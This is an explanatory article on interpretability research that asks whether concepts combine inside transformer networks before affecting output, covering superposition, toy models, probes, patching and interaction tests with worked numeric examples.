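# Whether concepts combine inside neural networks before they influence behaviour

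## What does it mean for concepts to combine inside a neural network?

Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program that computes with a very large set of numbers, which are set by training and not by a programmer. Nobody writes rules about Texas or deception into the network, but researchers can often find patterns of internal activity associated with such concepts. A concept here is anything a person can name and a network may represent. Many of these patterns are active at once. The network may combine them into something new and then act on the result, or each concept may influence the output separately.

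In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, forming an internal "Texas" pattern before it produces "Austin". It might also produce "Austin" without that pattern, if "Dallas" makes words that often appear near it more likely, "capital" makes the names of capitals more likely, and "Austin" gets a boost from both. The output would be the same either way, so finding out which happened requires examining the model's internal activity.

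### How a transformer processes text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

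At each layer and token position, the network holds one list of numbers, called its activation vector. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and the space of all possible activation vectors at a layer is called the representation space. This space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Layers in a transformer do not overwrite this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the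 update in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head (a layer has several) compares the vector at the current position with those at other positions, gives each a score, and copies over a transformed part of the high-scoring ones. A mask blocks later positions, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A simple nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

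If a network only added numbers and multiplied them by fixed weights, its response to two concepts together would be the sum of its responses to each. To respond to a pair in any other way, a transformer needs a nonlinear step, either the feed-forward nonlinearity or the attention scores, which multiply one activation vector with another.

### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation of how a list of numbers can represent a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in representation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it may or may not match a concept that people have a word for. The classic example comes from older word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so one fixed direction leads from male words to female ones.

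*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis in its barest form: the activation vector is the sum of one vector per concept. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version with strengths:

h = b + α₁·v₁ + α₂·v₂ + … + αₖ·vₖ

Here h is the activation vector, each v is a direction of length one, each α is the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a constant offset. One can estimate how strongly a concept is present by projecting h onto the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The directions are only nearly at right angles because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

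*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict the claim that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. Circular concepts can still combine by addition. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), each concept contributes a vector that may lie on a curve through several dimensions, and the activation vector is the sum of these contributions.

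### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept's value from a model's activation vectors. To train one, a researcher runs many inputs through the model, labels each recorded vector with the concept's value (for example, state or not a state), and fits the classifier to those pairs. If the probe then predicts the value accurately on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the concept. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

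A linear probe can also mislead about which features exist. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circles or red squares. A linear probe can detect red in this network by adding up all the red neurons, even though the network has no feature for red itself. The probe makes colour and shape look like separate concepts when the network represents only their combinations.

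Other tools change an activation during a run and measure the effect. In patching, researchers choose two inputs that differ in a controlled way, record an activation from one, and insert it at the same place while the model processes the other. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains that a layer counts as causally important if the inserted activation restores the output of the run it came from. For example, researchers could insert the activation from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas run and check whether the output changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In steering, they add a concept's direction to the activation vector and check whether the output shifts towards that concept. They often compute the direction by subtracting activations under one condition from activations under a contrasting one.

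Probes and steering need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … with nearly all the f's equal to zero

Training penalises both the error of the copy and the total activity of the f's, and the second penalty keeps most f's at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. People then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues found directions related to deception but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent deception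 without deceiving anyone.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest-level claim is that the activation vector carries some statistical trace of the feature, and the highest is that an account built on the feature predicts cases to which the account was not fitted. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but claims near the top require an intervention.

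### Four accounts of one answer

Suppose that at some point in the Dallas run, the concept "Dallas" has strength a and the concept "capital" has strength b. Let y be the score the model gives to "Austin". y could arise in four ways.

On the account of separate effects, each concept contributes a fixed amount per unit of strength:

y = w₁·a + w₂·b

The contributions can pass through what Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls "say X" features, which make the model produce X rather than detect X in the text. In an invented example, "Dallas" adds 3 points to "Austin" and 3 to "Houston", while "capital" adds 3 to "Austin" and 3 to "Sacramento". "Austin" then has 6 points, while "Houston" and "Sacramento" have 3 each. The model answers correctly without ever representing Texas, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it did anything more elaborate.

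Separate effects can't fully explain a result when one concept changes what another does. For example, to get both "not good" and "not bad" right, "not" has to lower the score for praise next to "good" and raise it next to "bad", and no single weight can do both. The interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses the term for whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond the general effects of the word "walk" and of being a verb. If the concepts have only separate effects, the interaction is zero. This result depends on the scale of measurement, because the step from scores to probabilities is nonlinear, so contributions that add up exactly as scores will not add up as probabilities.

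A computed combination is a new variable that the network derives from the two concepts, stores in the activation vector, and reads later:

c = f(a, b), then y = w₃·c

A single ReLU can combine two concepts. Let a and b each be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let c = ReLU(a + b − 1). Then c is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The inputs are still added together, but the threshold makes c respond only to the combination. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build simplified copies of language models from units of this sort. Each feature adds up its inputs from earlier features and becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

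In the Dallas example, where concepts first combine depends on how the network produces "Texas". "Texas" might come from "Dallas" together with the request for a state, or from "Dallas" alone. If it comes from "Dallas" alone, "Texas" is an intermediate step, and concepts combine only when "Texas" and "capital" together produce "say Austin". In both cases, the new feature helps explain the answer only if later layers use it.

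Interference can look much the same from outside. When two directions overlap, reading one of them picks up some of the other:

reading of a = a + (v₁·v₂)·b

Shi and colleagues call the two terms signal and cross-talk. If the overlap v₁·v₂ is 0.1 and "capital" has strength 5, the reading for "Dallas" is 0.5 too high. This error is a side effect of fitting many features into limited space and serves no function. By itself, it is purely additive. But suppose a later feature becomes active only when the reading for "Dallas" exceeds 1, and the true strength of "Dallas" is 0.8. The cross-talk raises the reading to 1.3, so the feature becomes active only because "capital" is present. A researcher would measure a real interaction between the two concepts, although the network had derived nothing useful from the pair.

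The last account, direct mapping, has no intermediate stage that anyone can find:

y = F(x), where x is the input as a whole

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) contrasts direct mapping with two-step processing, in which a model first computes z = f(x) and then g(z). In one of its tasks, the model is given a book's title and must produce the author's year of birth. The model may find the author and then the year, or go straight from title to year. For the Dallas prompt, direct mapping would mean that the training data contained a very similar sentence and the model memorised its ending. With separate effects, by contrast, "Dallas" and "capital" each make a contribution that researchers can measure and remove. Direct mapping is the hardest account to establish, because a better tool may find an intermediate result that another missed.

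The four accounts are compatible. A model can compute a combination for one task and use a direct mapping for another, and its early layers can only add up concepts that its later layers combine. A model can even use two routes for the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report both two-step reasoning and a shortcut for a prompt about Dallas.

### What counts as combining, and as "before"

Two concepts combine when a network computes a new term that depends on both jointly, which takes more than adding them to the same vector. If h = a·v₁ + b·v₂, with the two directions at right angles, a probe can recover a and b exactly, and a later layer can respond to either one regardless of the other. A combination adds a third term, c·v₃, where c depends jointly on a and b. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so concepts routinely share a vector, and finding two in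 the same vector doesn't show that the network has combined them.

Inside a transformer, "before" can mean at an earlier layer or at an earlier token position. In the Dallas prompt, the word "capital" comes before "Dallas", and attention only draws on the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "capital" contains nothing about Dallas at any layer. The two concepts can combine only at "Dallas" or a later token, such as the final "is". A researcher who tested the wrong position would find no combination and might wrongly conclude that there was none. A model that reasons in writing can also write out "Texas" and then read it back as input, which puts the intermediate step in the text. A claim that two concepts combine before the model answers therefore has to specify the layer and token position measured, as well as the model and the prompts.

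How concepts combine matters in practice because most methods for inspecting a model look at one concept at a time, and they work only if the effects of individual concepts predict their effect together. A hundred concepts, each present or absent, can occur in more than 10³⁰ combinations. If their effects add up, a hundred measurements, one per concept, are enough to predict the effect of any combination. But if the network computes new features from particular combinations, a monitor can check every concept on its list, find nothing unusual, and still miss the feature that drives the behaviour.

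## Does storing several concepts in one vector combine them?

A network that uses superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. The resulting interference sometimes makes two stored concepts look like a third.

### Why networks let features overlap

Two features, a and b, each either present (1) or absent (0), can share a single dimension. If a has the direction +1 and b has the direction −1, the stored number is h = a − b. The network reads a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as absent.

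Sharing a dimension is a good tradeoff when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues compare it with a network that stores only the first feature. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, dropping the second feature causes an error whenever that feature is present, with probability p. Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, with probability p². For features that occur once in 100 inputs, dropping one leads to an error on one input in 100, and sharing leads to an error on one in 10,000. Features that are rarely active are called sparse. Many features of language are sparse, since most words in most texts have nothing to do with any particular person or place.

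Storing both features this way depends on the ReLU. Without it, the second feature would read −1 whenever the first appeared. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements unaided. They built a small network that squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a shorter activation vector h and then tries to recover the list:

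h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h = Wx adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their strengths. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto every direction and gives one reading per feature. The matrix WᵀW lists how much each feature contributes to each reading. Its diagonal entries are the signal, and the other entries are the interference. The bias b then shifts each reading by a constant before the ReLU.

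In the artificial training data, each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features counted for more. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

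Elhage and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. The ReLU reduces the harm because it removes any interference that makes the reading of an absent feature negative. A slightly negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removes that too. The bias also lowers the readings of features that are present, so it cannot be very negative.

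### Two stored concepts that produce a third

In the pentagon, five features have directions of length one at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour. Each cell in the table gives a feature's reading before the bias, followed by its output after the bias and the ReLU.

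| Feature | Only 0° active | 0° and 72° active | 0° and 144° active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 → 0.690 | 1.309 → 0.999 | 0.191 → 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 → 0 | 1.309 → 0.999 | 0.618 → 0.308 |
| 144° | −0.809 → 0 | −0.500 → 0 | 0.191 → 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 → 0 | −1.618 → 0 | −0.500 → 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 → 0 | −0.500 → 0 | −0.500 → 0 |

With one feature active, the network identifies it correctly. The output is 0.69 instead of 1, but slightly longer directions, with a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, give an output of 1. The network also identifies two neighbouring features when both are active, since each raises the other's output.

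The features at 0 and 144 degrees are lost because each subtracts 0.809 from the other, leaving 0.191, which is below the threshold of 0.31. The absent feature at 72 degrees receives 0.309 from each of them and reaches 0.618, which is above the threshold. Suppose the features at 0, 72 and 144 degrees stood for "French", "music" and "tax". A network that stored "French" and "tax" together would then output only "music".

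The readout is only partly responsible. The directions at 0 and 144 degrees add up to a vector at exactly 72 degrees with length 0.618, which is identical to the vector for "music" alone at a strength of 0.618. If strengths can vary, no readout could distinguish the two cases. A readout designed for strengths of only 0 or 1 could, because "music" alone would have length 1.

A different bias would not help. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for how many simultaneous on-or-off features any bias can recover. The threshold it sets must be at least as high as the highest possible reading of an absent feature and lower than the lowest reading of a present one. For single features in the pentagon, these readings are 0.309 and 1, which leaves a wide gap for the threshold. For pairs, they are 0.618 and 0.191, so no threshold works.

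Of the ten possible pairs of features, only the five neighbouring pairs can be recovered when both features are active. The other five pairs add little to the training loss because they rarely occur. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon from features that were each active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, and exactly two non-neighbouring features are active on about 1%.

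The pentagon exaggerates how much two active features can change the reading of a third in a large model. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Two active features would then change a third one's reading by a few hundredths, far too little to look like a concept. In such a space, interference comes mainly from many small contributions adding up. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model on 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Networks below a critical width dropped some features altogether. In wider networks, which stored all the features, the error grew roughly with the square of the number of active features and shrank in proportion to the width. A phantom "music" in a wide network would therefore need many active features, or a few whose directions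 are unusually close.

### Composition and superposition

Olah distinguishes two ways of spreading information over several neurons, using examples the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Thorpe considered how neurons that are either on or off could represent sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours.

A local code, like the network in Olah's example of a misleading probe, has sixteen neurons, one per object. A semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle" together. Olah calls this composition. A dense code has four neurons, whose on-or-off values can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each object, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated objects. The dense code is the most extreme form of superposition, and its features are whole objects, as in the local code.

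Composition in Olah's sense is different from a computed combination. In the semi-local code, "red" and "circle" are active together, but no neuron depends on both. Suppose a neuron in the next layer should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With the local code, it can simply add the inputs for black circles and white triangles. With the semi-local code, no weighted sum of colours and shapes gives that result, so the network first needs a nonlinear step that computes which colour occurs with which shape.

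Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A fixed number of neurons can represent fewer features when those features can occur in more combinations. For example, ten on-or-off neurons can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Ten features that may occur in any combination use all 1,024, because each subset needs its own pattern. If no two features ever occur together, the same neurons can distinguish 1,024 features.

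Sparsity allows a compromise. If at most two features are active at a time, most combinations never occur, and the network can use their patterns to represent other features. By counting alone, ten on-off neurons could represent 44 features this way, because they have 1,024 patterns and there are only 991 ways to choose at most two of the 44 features. Thorpe's fourth code is similar. The colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. For example, green might be neurons A and B together and square might be D and E, so a green square switches on all four. The code can still represent colour and shape independently, although no single neuron stands for a particular colour or shape.

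The pentagon arrangement stores five features in two dimensions. This works because the features rarely occur together, but it causes errors when they do.

### Recovering the original concepts

Concepts can still be recovered separately when their directions overlap. This result comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. An activation vector with m entries gives m equations, and n features give n unknown strengths. If n is larger than m, infinitely many lists of strengths fit the vector. But if only k of the strengths are nonzero and the directions are suitable, one can find the true list by choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. This works for every possible choice of k active features.

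Shi and colleagues report that the width needed for such a search grows only as k·log(n/k), while a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as k². For 100 active features (k) out of a million (n), that is about 900 for the search and 10,000 for the linear readout, leaving out constants and some logarithms. Concepts with overlapping directions can therefore share a vector and remain perfectly separable, in which case storing them together has not combined them.

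This guarantee holds only for some sets of directions, and the pentagon is not one of them. Given the vector for "French" and "tax", the search would also return "music", because one feature at strength 0.618 has a smaller total strength than two features at strength 1. The guarantee also depends on how many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red and a salmon pink have the same vector. If at most two of the colours can be active, every vector has a single interpretation, but the code can no longer represent salmon pink.

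Another difficulty is that a network layer works more like the readout in the toy model than like a search. For well-spread directions and features that are on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that this simpler readout recovers almost every random set of up to about m/log n active features, but is guaranteed to recover every set only up to a size of about √m. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by one seventh, positively or negatively. Their formula guarantees recovery of any three active features, and they also show a set of six that the readout recovers. Whether concepts can be recovered together therefore depends on which concepts they are, as well as how many.

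Exact recovery also assumes that there is no noise. A network stores numbers with limited precision, and its activation vectors contain things that no list of features accounts for. Noise makes the angles between directions matter again, as a case with two features shows:

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + noise

To find a without picking up any of b, one has to measure h along the part of v₁ that is at right angles to v₂. If the angle between the two directions is θ, that part has length sin θ. The measurement therefore contains a·sin θ, and dividing by sin θ to get a also divides the noise:

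error in a = noise in that direction / sin θ

Without noise, one could recover the strengths of both concepts exactly, whether their directions were 90 or 10 degrees apart. Noise of 0.05 produces an error of 0.05 at 90 degrees, but an error of 0.29, almost six times as large, at 10 degrees. In practice, a network can therefore confuse two concepts with similar directions, which gives researchers some basis for predicting confusions from angles.

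### When interference helps

So far, the features have occurred independently, which is unrealistic. A text that mentions December, for example, is more likely than others to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that such correlations change how features are arranged. Features that occurred together took directions at right angles if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side, like the neighbours in the pentagon that survive together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

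If there was too little room even for that, the network merged the features of a correlated pair, keeping one direction for their sum and discarding their difference. Storage does fuse the two concepts in this case, because no later layer can recover which of them was present. But the fused feature still responds to each concept separately, and the responses add up, so the network loses a distinction without computing anything new.

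Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial data with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained the toy model to compress and restore these lists. The other words in a passage often helped the model restore a word, although in the standard account a word should be easiest to restore alone, because nothing interferes with it. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words made the model's estimate for "Beatles" better than when the word appeared alone.

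The mechanism uses the same bias and ReLU as before. Related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, raise the reading for "Beatles". "Beatles" on its own is barely readable. The bias is negative enough that the related words alone usually don't bring the reading above zero, but together with "Beatles" they do. This arithmetic resembles the unit c = ReLU(a + b − 1). A test for interaction would be positive, since word and context together have an effect that neither has alone, even though the network has only restored a word that was already in its input.

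In one of these networks, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words without a ReLU, despite the overlap. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. Helpful interference was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. This interference also grouped related words together and arranged the months in a circle. Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, which suggests that interference may also produce them there. However, the network in this study only restores lists of words, and the same shapes may have other causes in a language model.

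Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish incidental interference, which arises when unrelated features share space to save room, from structural interference, which reflects a relationship between features. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. "Rock" lowers the readings for "paper" and "scissors" by 0.5 each but leaves "heads" and "tails" unchanged, so a network can store a hand gesture and a coin toss together without interference between the two.

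These groups are easy to see in a table of pairwise overlaps for five features, but not for thousands in arbitrary order. Ivanov and colleagues instead analyse the matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same whatever the order of the features. They divide the representation space into the eigenspaces of this matrix, each of which is a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor. In the example, the eigenspaces are the plane, with a factor of 1.5, and the axis, with a factor of 2. Parts of features that lie in different eigenspaces cannot interfere with each other.

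This analysis identifies groups of features that don't interfere with each other's groups, but it shows less about what happens within a group. The matrix for the pentagon stretches every direction by 2.5, so all five features belong to one eigenspace. The analysis correctly allows for interference among them, but it doesn't show that "French" is preserved alongside "music" but not alongside "tax".

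### Concepts that take up several dimensions

Some concepts occupy more than one dimension by themselves. Modell studied how Llama 2-7b, an open language model, represents dates and places. The inputs were the names of about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and of about 17,400 places in the United States. The release dates lay along a curve that bends through several dimensions. These bends allow a linear readout to pick out a single decade. If the years lay on a straight line, the readout could only rise or fall steadily with the year. When Modell added vectors that followed the curve, the release years the model gave shifted accordingly, so the model uses this representation.

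The earlier arguments about overlap apply to the whole region that such a concept occupies, but when two values of the same concept are present, their sum can point at a third value. If the twelve months lie on a perfect circle, 30 degrees apart, the directions for January and March add up to a vector that points exactly at February. The same geometry turned "French" and "tax" into "music", but because February lies between January and March, a person looking at the vector might take it for a meaningful blend, although it is only a sum. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, further dimensions prevented this confusion, and a linear readout could tell the months apart almost perfectly.

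Curves and maps in representation space can arise without superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to determine in which direction one American city lies from another. It learned two coordinates for each city, and plotting them produced a map. The network was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The map reflects two numbers that the network needs for its task. The network represents each city in a separate vector, so nearby cities on the map do not interfere the way concepts in a shared vector can.

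### The same vector, with and without a combination

Overlap between directions also leaves open what later layers compute. Take the pentagon again and add one unit to the next layer. It reads the activation vector along the direction at 36 degrees, halfway between "French" and "music", and subtracts a threshold:

c = ReLU(reading at 36° − 1)

"French" and "music" each give a reading of 0.809 alone, which is too low to activate the unit. Together they give a reading of 1.618 and an output of 0.618. No other pair of features exceeds the threshold. The unit therefore combines the two concepts into a feature for French music, which later layers could act on. But the activation vector is the same whether or not the next layer contains such a unit, so someone who examined only the vector and the angles in it could not tell whether the network had one.

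Combining concepts doesn't require overlap either. A unit can apply the same kind of threshold to two directions at right angles, as in the example ReLU(a + b − 1). Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can also compute with features in superposition, so concepts can combine when they overlap, but overlap isn't evidence that they do.

The same is true of accidental mixing. Many overlapping concepts can share a vector without producing a phantom, because their overlaps are small, they rarely occur together, or the bias removes the interference. A phantom that does appear affects behaviour only if the next layer responds to it. If that layer responds to a phantom "music", for example, "French" and "tax" will together cause behaviour that neither would cause alone, even though training never favoured that response.

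## What would show that a combination of concepts causes a behaviour?

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) describes an example in which a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model mostly answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers, whatever their gender. For accountants and lecturers, it leans towards yes for men and no for women. The model might have combined "woman" and "medium-income job" into a new feature that later layers act on. Evidence for such a claim comes in five grades, listed here from weak to strong.

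| Grade | Finding | In the salary example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | A probe predicts the combination from activation vectors | A probe picks out women in medium-income jobs |
| 2. Interaction | The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | Being a woman lowers the score for "yes" more for accountants than for lawyers |
| 3. Removal | Removing only the combined feature, with its parts intact, removes the behaviour | The gap between male and female accountants closes, though probes still find gender and job |
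| 4. Insertion | Adding only the combined feature produces the behaviour | A male accountant gets the answer a female accountant would get, though probes still find a man |
| 5. Substitution | Replacing the feature with the same one reached from different parts changes nothing | The feature recorded for a female lecturer replaces the one for a female accountant, and the answer stays the same |

A strong result does not guarantee the weaker ones. For example, if another component cancels the effect of a combined feature, the interaction can be zero even though the feature exists and later layers read it.

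### What a probe can compute by itself

Suppose an activation vector stores only A and B, each with strength 0 or 1, along two perpendicular directions. A linear probe for "A and B" can add the two strengths. The total is 0 for neither, 1 for just one and 2 for both, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies the combination perfectly. The combining happens in the probe, and nothing in the vector depends on the pair. "Exactly one of A and B" is harder to detect, because no single threshold separates a total of 1 from both 0 and 2. Experiments on combined features therefore often use this exclusive-or.

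The opposite mistake is to find a separate concept where the network stores only combinations, as with the probe for "red" in Olah's network of coloured shapes. An intervention would expose this mistake, because adding the probe's "red" direction to the vector would activate the representations of every red object at once, which no single object does.

A probe can also rely on cues that have little to do with the concept. Shi and colleagues report that probes for castling rights scored 0.89 even on a version, with random weights, of a transformer that reads chess games as lists of moves. The probes scored this high because castling rights correlate with the move number and with the format of the list. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of its score comes from such cues.

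### The two-by-two test

To measure an interaction, researchers compare four conditions: neither concept, A alone, B alone, and both. They then calculate how far the result for both departs from the result for neither plus the two separate effects:

interaction = y(both) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

Here y can be a logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability. For a choice between two answers, y is the difference between their logits, and the probability of the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Suppose each concept adds 2 to a logit that starts at −3:

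| | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 |

The concepts have purely separate effects on the logit, yet the probabilities show a large interaction. The curve that turns logits into probabilities is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same 2-point rise in the logit raises the probability by 0.22 the first time and by 0.46 the second. Conversely, probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 show no interaction, but the corresponding logits have an interaction of about −0.54.

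In the salary example, separate effects can look like a combination when measured in probabilities. Suppose the job adds 5 to the logit for "yes" for lawyers, 0 for accountants and −5 for painters, while gender adds 1 for men and −1 for women. The probability of "yes" is then 0.73 for male accountants and 0.27 for female accountants, but the gap between men and women is less than 0.02 for lawyers and painters. Gender seems to matter only for medium-income jobs, although its effect on the logit is the same for every job.

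Logits are usually the better scale for measuring interactions, because the last step of a transformer adds up contributions to them. Some interactions appear on any scale that preserves the order of the values. For example, adding "not" to "good" and to "bad" has effects in opposite directions, and no such rescaling can make those effects equal.

Researchers can run the test with four prompts or by steering inside the network. With prompts, an interaction could arise anywhere between the input and the output. If researchers instead add the directions for A and B at one layer, the interaction must arise after that addition, because the addition itself is linear. The interaction still might not come from a combined feature. Transformers rescale the activation vector before each step, so adding A shrinks the contribution of B.

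### Interactions that patching can hide

The same formula applies to patching. Suppose a researcher has an original input and a changed one. The researcher can measure a component's effect by inserting its original activation into the run on the changed input, or by inserting its changed activation into the run on the original input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two measurements differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

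This difference can be large. Many patching experiments use the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". On this task, the two measurements ranked GPT-2 medium's attention heads in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

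Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why similar inputs give similar rankings. The interaction between a component and the rest of the network shrinks as the change in either gets smaller, and it is zero if the later computation is only a weighted sum plus a constant. A test on nearly identical prompts can therefore miss an interaction that would appear with less similar prompts.

Patching one component at a time can also miss an interaction. Suppose an upstream component has output u and feeds a downstream one with output d, and normally d = m·u + k. When researchers patch the upstream component, the downstream one recomputes and the pair stays on this line. When they patch the downstream component, u stays at its normal value u₀. The following term is zero in all of these runs:

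(u − u₀)·(d − m·u − k)

Two explanations of the network that differ only by this term fit the data equally well but predict different results when both components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider all formulas up to the third degree for components connected in this linear way. With two components, patching one component at a time determines only 7 of the formula's 10 free coefficients. With five components, it determines 16 of 56.

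Real connections are not exactly linear, and single patches always detected some of the interaction in the three language models that Kadu and colleagues tested. But in 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted measured more than ten times as large (in mean square) when they patched both components together. They also ran all four conditions on two connected attention heads that GPT-2 small uses in the indirect-object task. In the median run, changing the upstream head altered the effect of the downstream head's output by only 2.62% of its typical size. The two heads' effects are therefore nearly additive, which patching each head separately could not have shown.

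### Removing or inserting only the combination

Goyal and colleagues give two conditions for saying that a concept separates two behaviours. Swapping its value must turn one behaviour into the other for at least some inputs, and swapping any other single concept must never do so. Gender, for example, meets both conditions for male and female accountants. For a combined feature, the intervention must also leave the concepts that make up the feature unchanged.

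Removing or adding a proposed combined direction doesn't by itself show that the combination causes a behaviour, because doing so can also remove or add the individual concepts. Suppose a vector contains only the two concepts, h = v₁ + v₂, and a researcher proposes u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 as the combined direction. Since h = √2·u, removing u from h leaves nothing, and the behaviour disappears because both concepts are gone. Adding u to another vector likewise adds both concepts.

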